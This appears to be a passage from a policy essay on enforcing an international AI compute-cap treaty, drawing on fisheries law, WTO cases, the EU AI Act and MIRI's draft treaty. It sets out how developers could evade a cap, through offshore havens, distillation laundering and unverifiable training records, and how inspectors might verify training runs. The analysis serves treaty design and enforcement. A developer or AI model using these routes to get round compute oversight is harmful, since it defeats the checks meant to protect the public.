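Thailand shows that a warning can lead to major reforms when the exporter depends on the market. After its yellow card in April 2015, the government rewrote its fisheries law, put tracking devices on commercial vessels and set up centres to inspect them as they left and returned to port. The Commission withdrew the card in January 2019 without banning Thai fish. Thai legislators later moved to loosen parts of the law at the fishing industry's request, which suggests that some reforms depended on continued pressure.

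In a mostly favourable 2022 assessment, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, concluded that cards had led to reforms in most of the countries concerned and that certificates had made fish easier to trace. The finding on reforms mainly concerns changes in the law, which are easier to verify than a fall in illegal catches. The auditors were less satisfied with the EU's own members, whose checks varied so much in scope and quality that an importer might benefit from choosing one port over another.

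Evidence on trade is thinner. Victoria Mundy's 2018 study for a coalition of environmental groups looked for shifts in EU imports after the EU introduced certificates and cards. It found some unusual movements of fish between EU countries, but customs data could not show whether importers were avoiding strict inspectors or responding to prices. Fish that the EU refuses can also be sold elsewhere. The EU then imports less illegally caught fish, but the vessel catches as much as before, perhaps for a lower price.

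Critics also accuse the EU of choosing easy targets. The Commission has given yellow cards to major fishing powers and exporters, including South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. But the eight countries that had received red cards by early 2025 were all modest suppliers, of which Sri Lanka was probably the largest. China has never had even a yellow card, though its flag is the most common on lists of illegal fishing vessels. The Commission can answer that the large exporters reformed in time or are still negotiating. This is true of several, but it does not explain why China has never received a card. A ban on Chinese seafood would hurt European processors and invite retaliation.

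Members of a compute treaty would face the same temptation. They could easily refuse AI services from a small haven, but they might hesitate to refuse those from a country that supplied their chips or bought their exports.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import bans and discrimination between members' products. Exceptions include measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, or that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources. A country that uses an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or use the exception to disguise protectionism.

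In an early case, the United States banned Canadian tuna after Canada seized American fishing boats in 1979. A panel rejected the American conservation defence in 1982, partly because the United States had not restricted its own catch or consumption of all the species the ban covered. A government that bans foreign products to conserve a resource therefore has to restrain its own industry too.

In the leading case on country-by-country bans, the United States refused shrimp from countries that did not make their boats protect sea turtles as American boats had to. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but not how the United States had applied it. American officials had negotiated seriously with only some countries, and they demanded essentially the same programme everywhere. They also turned away shrimp caught with approved turtle-saving nets if it came from an uncertified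 country. After the United States made the rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with the countries it had neglected, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

ICCAT's practice fits these rulings fairly well. It negotiated before banning imports, and it could act against members as well as outsiders. NOAA (1996) reports that members that repeatedly exceeded their quotas could face import bans as a last resort. ICCAT's rules later required that trade measures be a last resort, not discriminate and respect WTO agreements. According to DeSombre's slides, the WTO's secretariat has called the measures of ICCAT and the Antarctic commission appropriate, though its opinion does not bind a panel. No panel has ruled on the EU's red cards.

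### Certifying countries for AI

The scheme closest to a system of cards for AI is the one by Trager and colleagues, introduced earlier, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries and members would refuse AI products from the rest. To earn a certificate, a country would have to license three things:

- the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold, for which the proposal gives 10^24 FLOP as an example;
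- companies that train such models;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

Before a training run, the developer would tell its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The organization would examine the country's laws and whether officials enforced them, but would normally let the national regulator inspect companies. This would protect trade secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf.

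The import ban would cover not only AI models from uncertified countries but also products developed using them, so a car designed with such a model could be barred. This would make evasion much less profitable if customs officers could tell which models had been used to develop a product.

Trager and colleagues use civil aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines. If the American regulator finds that a country does not meet international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have similar policies. A government that wants its airlines to reach the main markets therefore has to supervise them properly, even though the organization cannot punish anyone itself.

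The mechanism behind such systems is more persuasive than their reported successes. Trager and colleagues note that yearly air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but aircraft and navigation also improved enormously. They add that the share of countries complying with international rules against money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much money laundering fell as a result.

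They also cite a large study of treaties, but claim more than it supports. They say agreements with "a trade component" are much more likely to achieve their aims. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies, combined the results of the 82 better ones, and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those *governing* trade and finance. That exception includes a treaty that lowers tariffs, but not one that limits AI training and punishes outsiders with import bans, because its subject is safety or security.

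The study gives the proposal some indirect support. Its published summary, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, also makes an exception for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement could make treaties in other fields more effective. An import ban is a form of enforcement, so a compute treaty with a ban may well do better than one without it. But the finding covers enforcement in general and does not show that trade penalties work better than other kinds.

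Trager and colleagues expect AI bans to pass the WTO's necessity test, which weighs how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. Their case is reasonable for a well-designed ban backed by an international standard, but they do not discuss a difficulty raised by the shrimp ruling. Certification by country would exclude careful developers because of their governments' carelessness, much as the United States had excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods in uncertified countries. A safer design would admit a model from an uncertified country if its developer could prove it had followed the rules.

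The security exception may also be narrower than their account suggests. They quote the words that let a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but for ordinary goods the provision applies only in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. A binding decision by the UN Security Council would provide a stronger legal basis.

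The WTO has already ruled on market access for an online service. Antigua, a Caribbean island that hosted many gambling websites, complained when the United States shut them out of its market. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic betting on horse races. A State hosting AI developers could bring a similar complaint if WTO members banned its services while tolerating comparable models at home. Even if it won, it might gain little. The WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate with measures worth only $21 million a year, and the United States kept its restrictions.

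Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also include import bans on AI services in their proposed agreement, alongside controls on chips. Because the United States and China would both be founding members, a developer outside the agreement would lose two of the largest markets. But import bans would not be enough on their own, because MIRI fears what a superhuman model might do as soon as it exists, and a ban takes effect only when somebody tries to sell the model.

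### The European rule for models trained elsewhere

The EU's AI Act already applies to developers outside Europe, but it sets conditions on sale rather than banning models from certain countries. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has the same duties whether it trained the model in Texas, Malaysia or Paris. European ports likewise hold merchant ships to the same rules even if their flag states haven't joined the relevant treaties.

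The developer must document how it trained the model, including the computation used, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. One of the act's recitals (non-binding explanatory passages) extends the copyright duty to training in other jurisdictions, which would close the kind of gap that helped Stability AI in the English courts. A developer based outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative in the EU.

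The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

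The EU AI Act does not cap compute. A developer may train with 10^27 FLOP if it manages the risks as the law requires, so the EU has no reason to check whether the run would have been legal in another State. But a cap would fit the Act's legal framework quite well. If the EU joined a compute treaty, it could ban anyone from offering a model above the limit in the EU, wherever the model comes from, and enforce the ban with the Commission's existing powers.

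Developers can avoid Europe's market-access conditions by leaving Europe out. Meta did this from 2024 onwards with Llama models that could process images, whose licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Fish exporters can similarly send a refused catch to another country. Market-access conditions work best when the market is too valuable to abandon, and the combined market of a treaty's members would be much harder to give up than Europe's alone.

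### Products that never pass through customs

A fishing company has to bring its catch ashore to get paid, but a developer can use a model in several other ways, and import conditions work better on some of these than on others.

| How the developer uses the model | What members could do |
|---|---|
| Sells access to it over the internet | Forbid companies to subscribe, stop payments and block the service |
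| Gives the weights secretly to a partner in a member State | Investigate the partner, if they learn of it |
| Releases the weights openly | Forbid companies to host or use them, but not prevent every download |
| Uses it only inside the company | Very little, unless they can trace other products back to it |

Paid online services are the best target for market-access conditions. A developer with a popular chatbot needs millions of customers, banks to handle their payments and large companies willing to sign contracts. Many private users could get around a block, but a bank or carmaker would be unlikely to risk a penalty to use a forbidden model. If a treaty's members include most rich countries, customers elsewhere would be a poor substitute for a developer that has to recover billions of dollars in training costs.

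An open release has no seller, and there may be no importer to fine. Once people have copied the weights to thousands of computers, members cannot recall them. Miotti's proposed ban on possession and use would give prosecutors a law to enforce at home, but searching private computers for model weights would be intrusive and often futile. Members could still deter the release to some extent, because a developer that gives away its model gives up most of the income from selling it.

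Market-access conditions are even harder to apply to internal use. A developer could use a forbidden model to trade shares, design drugs or write software, and sell only the results. The AI Act mostly does not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose would cover many of the resulting products on paper, but software written with a forbidden model may look just like software written with a permitted one, or by a person.

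Import bans put pressure on companies that relocate for profit and on host States that expect to profit from them. They put little pressure on a government that wants a model for its own army or intelligence service and is willing to pay for it, because that government need not sell anything.

### The missing record of origin

An official cannot tell from a model's weights where the developer trained it, even when the model is openly on sale. An inspector can sometimes identify a fish's species and stock from its DNA, but a file of weights need not contain any comparable trace of the data centre or country, and copying the file does not change it.

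The amount of computation is also difficult to establish. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the training computation is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Suppose two developers each sell a model with 70 billion parameters. One trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion:

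- 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP;
- 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The smaller run is legal under a cap of 10^24, while the larger uses more than six times that amount. Both files have the same number of parameters and take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The model from the larger run would probably do better on tests, but a good result could also come from better data or methods. If the developer sells only online access, the official does not see the file and may also have to guess the parameter count, N.

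A developer can also launder a model through what AI researchers call distillation. The developer could train a large model offshore, use it to generate millions of worked answers, and train a smaller model on those answers at home, within the cap. This resembles moving an illegal catch at sea to a licensed vessel, which then lands the fish under its own papers. The smaller model's training records could be accurate and still omit the forbidden run that made it capable.

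### What a training certificate would have to prove

An AI counterpart of the catch certificate would have to establish at least five facts:

- **Identity.** The model on sale is the one that inspectors examined. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can show this for a fixed set of weights. Each later round of training would need a new entry.
- **Place.** The developer trained it on particular chips in particular data centres, all in countries that the members accept.
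- **Size.** The total computation stayed below the cap, including post-training and any work done elsewhere.
- **Ancestry.** The developer declared any earlier model from which it started and any model that wrote its training data.
- **Ownership.** The certificate names the people who control the developer, so that a banned company cannot return under another name.

Some of this may be technically feasible. Trager and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights during training, and the developer would save copies of the weights at different stages, along with the data and settings used between them. An inspector would pick some stages at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the results matched.

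Checking a training run by repeating parts of it need not take nearly as much compute as the original run. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could complete in about seven hours. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stages and the inspector checked 100 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Getting the records is the difficult part, because the method requires chips that record hashes reliably, a developer that keeps its files and an inspector with access to valuable secrets.

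Even a perfect record would cover only the model that the developer submitted, not a second model that the company had trained elsewhere and kept for itself. Similarly, a catch certificate for one shipment does not cover fish that the same vessel sold to another country. To rule out a second model, inspectors would need to know about every large cluster the developer could use, which would require cooperation from every host State. This is the best argument for judging countries as well as products, even though doing so is unfair to careful developers in badly governed places.

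Who signs the certificate would matter as much as the technology behind it. The flag State validates a catch certificate, and the host State would be the natural authority to validate one for a training run. But a host State that profits from attracting developers who want to escape the cap could sign whatever they asked, so members would have to insist on using their own inspectors or refuse that State's certificates.

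Models that already exist would need separate treatment, because developers may not have kept suitable records. Members could register the hashes of those models when the scheme began and exempt them from the certificate requirement. Without a fixed list, a developer could present a model from a forbidden new run as an old one.

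## The responsibility of flag, host and home States

Refusing port calls, chips or sales puts pressure on a vessel or a developer. International law can also put pressure on flag, host and home States that fail to control the companies they have power over. At sea, this approach has produced clear duties but few penalties.

### When a company's act counts as the State's

In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on when a State is responsible for breaking international law. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat several of them as customary law. Article 2, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), requires that the conduct be attributable to the State and that it breach one of that State's international obligations.

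A private company's conduct usually fails the first condition. The main exceptions are:

- the law of the State empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, and the company is acting in that capacity (Article 5);
- the company acts on the State's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- the State acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

Under Article 5, LISCR's decision to grant a ship Liberian nationality counts as Liberia's, because LISCR is doing the government's work. Decisions by the Emirati company that ran Gabon's register counted as Gabon's for the same reason. But a State is not responsible for papers that a fraudulent registry issues in its name.

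Catching tuna and training a model are not government functions. If a Gulf monarchy orders a company to train a forbidden model for its army, the training counts as the monarchy's own act under Article 8. Allowing the company to rent chips is not enough, and owning the company is usually not enough either, unless the State also directs the training.

The second condition protects non-parties, because under Article 13 a State breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. A non-party's defence ministry could exceed a compute cap in its own data centre without breaching the treaty.

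A State can also be responsible for helping another State to break the law, but Article 16 applies only if the act would be wrongful for the helper too. Suppose a member of a compute treaty secretly trains a forbidden model in a non-party's data centre. The member has broken the treaty, but the non-party could lawfully have trained the same model itself, so Article 16 does not make it responsible for helping. The article also does not cover a member that sells chips to a non-party for such a run, because the treaty's cap does not bind the non-party. A compute treaty would therefore need its own ban on assistance.

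The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the basic principle that each State is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. Conduct includes omissions, so a State that does nothing about a company can be responsible for its inaction if some other rule required it to act.

### What a flag State has to do

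Seven West African States asked ITLOS in 2013 what flag States must do about illegal fishing in other countries' waters. Most fisheries in the region were already fully exploited or over-exploited (Stephens 2015, *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*). The tribunal's advisory opinion has legal authority but, unlike a judgment, is not binding.

According to ITLOS (2015), the flag State must:

- forbid its vessels to fish in the West African States' exclusive economic zones without permission;
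- ensure that the vessels carry proper markings;
- monitor them and enforce the rules, with penalties that deter offenders and take away their profits;
- investigate when a coastal State reports a vessel, act if appropriate, and tell the coastal State what it has done.

These are duties of "due diligence", or reasonable care. The flag State must make its best efforts to prevent illegal fishing, but it does not have to guarantee success. The judges held by 18 votes to 2 that a vessel's offence is not in itself attributable to the flag State. The flag State is liable only if it has failed to take reasonable care, according to the ITLOS press release *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015).

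If a vessel poaches off Senegal, its flag State is not liable to Senegal as long as that State had proper laws, monitored its fleet and punished the owner. If the flag State ignored Senegal's report, it is liable for that neglect.

The duty applies even to flag States outside the West African fisheries convention, because it comes from UNCLOS, which those States have joined. It is therefore consistent with the rule that treaties do not bind outsiders. The opinion covers only the seven States' own zones, not the high seas, where most RFMO catch limits apply. A compute cap would have no older, broader AI treaty to impose a similar duty on States that had not agreed to the cap.

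An arbitral tribunal applied the same standard in 2016, in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. It found that China, through its government ships, had tolerated fishing by Chinese vessels in Philippine waters and had failed to stop its fishermen from taking endangered species. The Philippines had not asked for money, and China rejected the ruling. No international court seems to have ordered a flag State to pay for its vessels' illegal fishing, so the standard has so far been more useful in diplomacy than as a threat of damages.

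### "Sponsoring States of convenience"

The 2015 opinion took its idea of reasonable care from an earlier opinion about seabed mining. UNCLOS gives the International Seabed Authority control over mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A private company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a member State. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, had agreed to sponsor a company and wanted to know what it might have to pay if something went wrong.

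In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed chamber of ITLOS said that a sponsoring State must use its power over companies that have its nationality and are under its control. Riskier activities require more care, and measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as technology improves. A sponsoring State also cannot wait for scientific certainty before acting if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

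The chamber held that the general rules apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring States, although the precautions expected of a State can depend on its technical capability. If poor States had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to escape strict rules. The chamber warned against the spread of sponsoring States "of convenience", evidently alluding to flags of convenience.

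ITLOS also distinguished a sponsoring State's duty to supervise a company from its direct duties, such as helping the Authority exercise control. This distinction is useful for drafting a treaty because a State can argue for years about whether its supervision was reasonable, but a failure to file a required report is easier to prove.

A sponsoring State is liable for damage caused by its contractor only if the State failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. If it took proper care, it owes nothing, even if the contractor damages the seabed.

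### Laws that follow the owner

A flag State that sells its flag has little reason to supervise the buyer. The owner's home State may have more power over the people who profit, because they often live, bank and keep property there. The European Commission says the EU's rules on illegal fishing apply to EU operators anywhere in the world and "under any flag". The rules therefore cover Europeans behind foreign vessels, whereas the cards for exporting countries put pressure on governments. As adopted in 2008, the regulation required member States to set the maximum fine for serious offences at no less than five times the value of the catch.

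Spain has used such powers against owners from Galicia, its main fishing region. In January 2015 a New Zealand patrol found the vessels *Kunlun*, *Songhua* and *Yongding* fishing for toothfish near Antarctica, apparently under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Spanish officials traced them to a network around the Vidal family and searched company offices. In 2016 the government imposed fines of about €17.8 million on companies and people it connected with the vessels, under a fisheries law that Parliament had strengthened in 2014.

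In December 2016, however, Spain's Supreme Court ended the criminal case because Spanish courts had no jurisdiction over alleged fishing offences on foreign vessels on the high seas. The fisheries law expressly covered Spaniards who worked through foreign vessels, but the criminal code did not.

The Vidal case is the best-known example of a home State acting against owners, but one large case does not show that such laws deter owners in general. To enforce these laws, officials also have to find out who the owners are. The 2008 version of the EU regulation only told member States to encourage their nationals to declare interests in foreign-flagged vessels, so owners who wanted to hide their interests could choose not to declare them.

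### The Metals Company and the seabed

Nauru's contractor now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. For years the company worked through the Seabed Authority, with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors. But the Authority had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining, and in March 2025 the company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead.

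The United States has never joined UNCLOS. Its own 1980 seabed mining law lets NOAA license American companies to mine in international waters. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to speed up such licences, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later. In January 2026 NOAA introduced a combined procedure for exploration and mining. The company promptly submitted a new application covering about 65,000 square kilometres, up from about 25,000 in its first request for a mining permit. At that point it still had no permit to mine, and its old exploration contract under Nauru's sponsorship was due to expire in July 2026.

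The Metals Company used an American company to seek an American licence, much as the Greek shipowner formed a Liberian company to get a Liberian flag. But the United States is a great power with large markets and a government eager for the minerals. The case is therefore closer to an AI developer moving to a United States that had stayed out of a compute treaty than to one moving to a small haven.

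The United States argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas for any country that has not agreed to give it up. Many UNCLOS members reply that the seabed regime has become customary law and binds all countries. No court has settled the question. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations, which put the company's existing contracts at some risk.

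Canada supports a moratorium on seabed mining, but by early 2026 it had not stopped the company from pursuing the American licence. Its duty to do so is not entirely clear. UNCLOS requires members to ensure that their nationals mine the seabed only as the convention allows, but ITLOS, in its 2011 opinion, read the provision as addressed to sponsoring States, because nobody could mine without a sponsor. It did not consider a company that drops its sponsors and relies on the law of a non-party. A compute treaty should avoid this gap by giving the home State duties whether or not it has approved the developer's work.

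The company still needs partners in countries that belong to UNCLOS. The Swiss-based contractor Allseas owns the mining ship, a Japanese smelter has processed trial batches, and Korea Zinc bought a stake in 2025. UNCLOS forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. If those governments enforced this against their own firms, an American licence would be worth much less. So far, the case shows that a company can get a licence from a country outside a treaty, but not that it can run a business under that licence if the treaty's members resist.

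### Reasonable care by a host State

A State that rents out large clusters has more control than most flag States. Its inspectors can drive to the data centre, and it can cut off the power. Applied to a compute cap, the duties in the 2015 opinion would require it to:

- know where its large clusters are and who owns them;
- forbid operators to host runs above the cap, and make them check who their customers are and who controls those customers;
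- monitor large jobs while they are running;
- impose penalties that make illegal hosting unprofitable;
- investigate reports from other members quickly enough to stop a run.

The fourth duty requires larger fines than a government might expect. Suppose a provider makes a profit of $400,000 on a run of 10^24 FLOP, for which the customer pays about $1.4 million, and inspectors catch one such job in ten. If the State confiscates only the profit from the jobs it catches, illegal hosting is still profitable. For the expected loss to exceed the expected gain, the State must also impose a fine of more than 0.9 × $400,000 / 0.1, or $3.6 million. This calculation ignores any extra that the customer pays for silence.

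How quickly a State must respond matters even more. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a member would have 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then ordered a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. That could be fast enough for a thousand H100s, which need 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster the size of the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia would finish the same run in nine hours, before the host had to acknowledge the concern.

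For large clusters, then, investigating reports is not reasonable care unless the host also monitors the chips continuously. The 2011 opinion supports a stricter standard for these clusters, since riskier activities require more care. It also suggests that the standard should rise over time. If chips that reliably count their own operations became available, a host that kept renting out large clusters without them might no longer be taking enough care.

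### The duty not to assist

The MIRI draft also covers people and money across borders. Under Article VIII, parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. Examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing chips and helping others to collaborate. Scher and colleagues have in mind a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three States would have to stop the part under its control, so none could excuse inaction by blaming the others.

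Suppose a Californian company sets up a laboratory in a State outside the treaty. Its founder is American, a London fund pays for the work, and a Dutch engineer runs the experiments from home. If all three home States belong to the treaty, the United States must act against the founder and the company, Britain against the fund, and the Netherlands against the engineer. The host State has no duty to act, but the laboratory loses its founder, its money and an engineer.

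A treaty cannot normally punish the founder directly, so each member has to pass a law that does. Scher and colleagues would require every member to have an agency that imposes penalties severe enough to deter banned research. MIRI says the resulting duties "travel with people and organizations".

The draft's wording does not quite achieve this. The ban on assistance is addressed to the parties, and the duty to stop private research covers entities "within its jurisdiction". After the Spanish ruling, a court might not apply those words to a citizen working abroad. The ban on assistance also concerns research, such as work on more efficient training methods. A very large training run that used only well-known methods would break the limit in Article IV, but an investor who paid for it abroad might argue that it was not research.

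Lawyers could correct these drafting faults. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a book, the team concedes that it is "not well-versed in international law". A better clause would require each member to forbid its nationals, its residents and the companies they control from funding, staffing or supplying any training run above the cap, wherever it takes place.

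### Objections to the duty

States commonly apply some of their laws to citizens abroad, such as those against bribing foreign officials. Enforcement is harder, because American police cannot arrest the founder in the host State without that State's consent. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and it would not be one in a haven for AI developers. In practice, the home State can seize assets, cancel contracts and wait for the founder to return.

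Home States meet more resistance from host States when they try to regulate their companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies on their soil to honour their contracts, and Washington withdrew the measure within months. A host State could likewise order a local subsidiary to continue AI training that the home State had prohibited. A treaty would reduce such conflicts between its parties, but not with States outside it.

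Nationality is also an imperfect way to identify the people who matter, because many researchers at American companies are foreigners. If an Indian researcher left California for a non-party, the United States would lose its strongest hold over her, and India would have a duty to act only if it had joined the agreement. Companies can also reincorporate in another country, and some people would give up their citizenship for enough money.

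The more serious objection is that a ban covering teaching and publishing restricts the research freedom of people who don't want to work for a fugitive laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They argue that the restrictions are narrow because they exempt applied work such as medical diagnosis. But the treaty's officials would decide where the boundary lies and could move it later.

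The American government has restricted dangerous knowledge before, but the precedents don't settle whether it may do so this broadly. Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the act violated freedom of speech.

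To stop relocation, members need only the narrower ban on funding, staffing and supplying training runs above the cap. That ban would not restrict teaching or publishing, and would probably survive a court challenge more easily than the research ban, which is meant to keep better training methods from making the cap obsolete. A government could reasonably accept the narrower ban and reject the research ban, but it would then have to lower the cap as methods improved.

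Governments can also pay people to stay. MIRI suggests funded positions in safer research for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a haven to hire. The model for this is a centre that opened in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, so even generous salaries would cost little compared with a single large computing cluster.

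### A host State that joined nothing

In the first test case, a State outside the treaty rents 100,000 chips to a developer seeking to avoid the cap. That State has broken no treaty, so the members would have to rely on customary law, which forbids a State from knowingly letting its territory be used to violate other States' rights and requires it to take care to prevent serious cross-border harm.

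The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that States outside the climate treaties still have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a non-party that does not cooperate with the treaties' parties has to show that its policies meet that duty. But the court could rely on decades of scientific agreement about greenhouse gases, whereas experts disagree about whether a large training run endangers anyone. Even if customary law required a host State to take care, it would not follow that the limit was 10^24 FLOP.

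The lack of a clear breach also restricts how members may respond. They can refuse to sell chips to the non-party, because they have no obligation to supply them. But they cannot suspend their obligations to it, as they could if it had committed a wrongful act. An attack on the data centre would be harder still to justify. Under the MIRI draft, parties would agree not to treat such "Protective Actions" as aggression, but a non-party has not agreed to this. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, including pre-emptive action, but many governments accept that right only when an attack has begun or is imminent.

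State responsibility is weakest against the host State when the situation most resembles a flag of convenience. The members have a better chance of acting against the developer's citizens, investors and suppliers at home.

### A host State that joined but does not inspect

In the second case, the host signs the treaty and passes a model law but never inspects its data centres. The two ITLOS opinions are most useful here. Passing a law without enforcing it is not reasonable care, and the host cannot excuse itself because a private company did the training.

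The MIRI draft gives States direct duties to register clusters, update the register and admit inspectors. A State breaches these duties as soon as it fails to perform them, so the other members need not wait for an illegal training run before holding it responsible. This is a great advantage in a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, because compensation afterwards might be worthless. A host earning millions of dollars in rent would have little excuse for failing to register clusters on grounds of poverty, and it could be lent inspectors under the treaty.

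The draft's weak point is its Executive Council, which can demand extra monitoring, make the host give up chips or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block any penalty against a host that was its close ally. A challenge inspection needs the same consensus. Other members could still accuse the host of a breach, but no court could hear the case unless the treaty gave one jurisdiction.

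### A home State that is content to see its firm leave

In the third case, the answer depends on whether the home State has joined. A non-party home State has no duty to restrain the company. China apparently had no objection when its companies trained models in Malaysia, and no rule required it to object.

A member that lets its developer leave is in a much weaker legal position. Under the 2011 opinion, a State should use the power it has over its companies. A government would struggle to claim it had done its best if it could have blocked chip exports or frozen the company's assets but did not. The company's later change of nationality would not excuse the government's earlier failure to act, or end its duties towards citizens who still owned or financed the company.

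A reluctant government can do just enough to make neglect hard to prove. It might pass a law, open an investigation and let it stall, or express regret as the company's founders leave the country. A treaty should therefore require governments to take specific steps that others can check, such as making developers get a licence before they move large numbers of chips or their model weights abroad, and publishing a record of refusals and prosecutions.

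Even those duties would be hard to enforce against the most important home States. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and under the MIRI draft each government could veto a finding against itself. The other members could protest or threaten to leave the treaty, but leaving would release still more developers from the cap.
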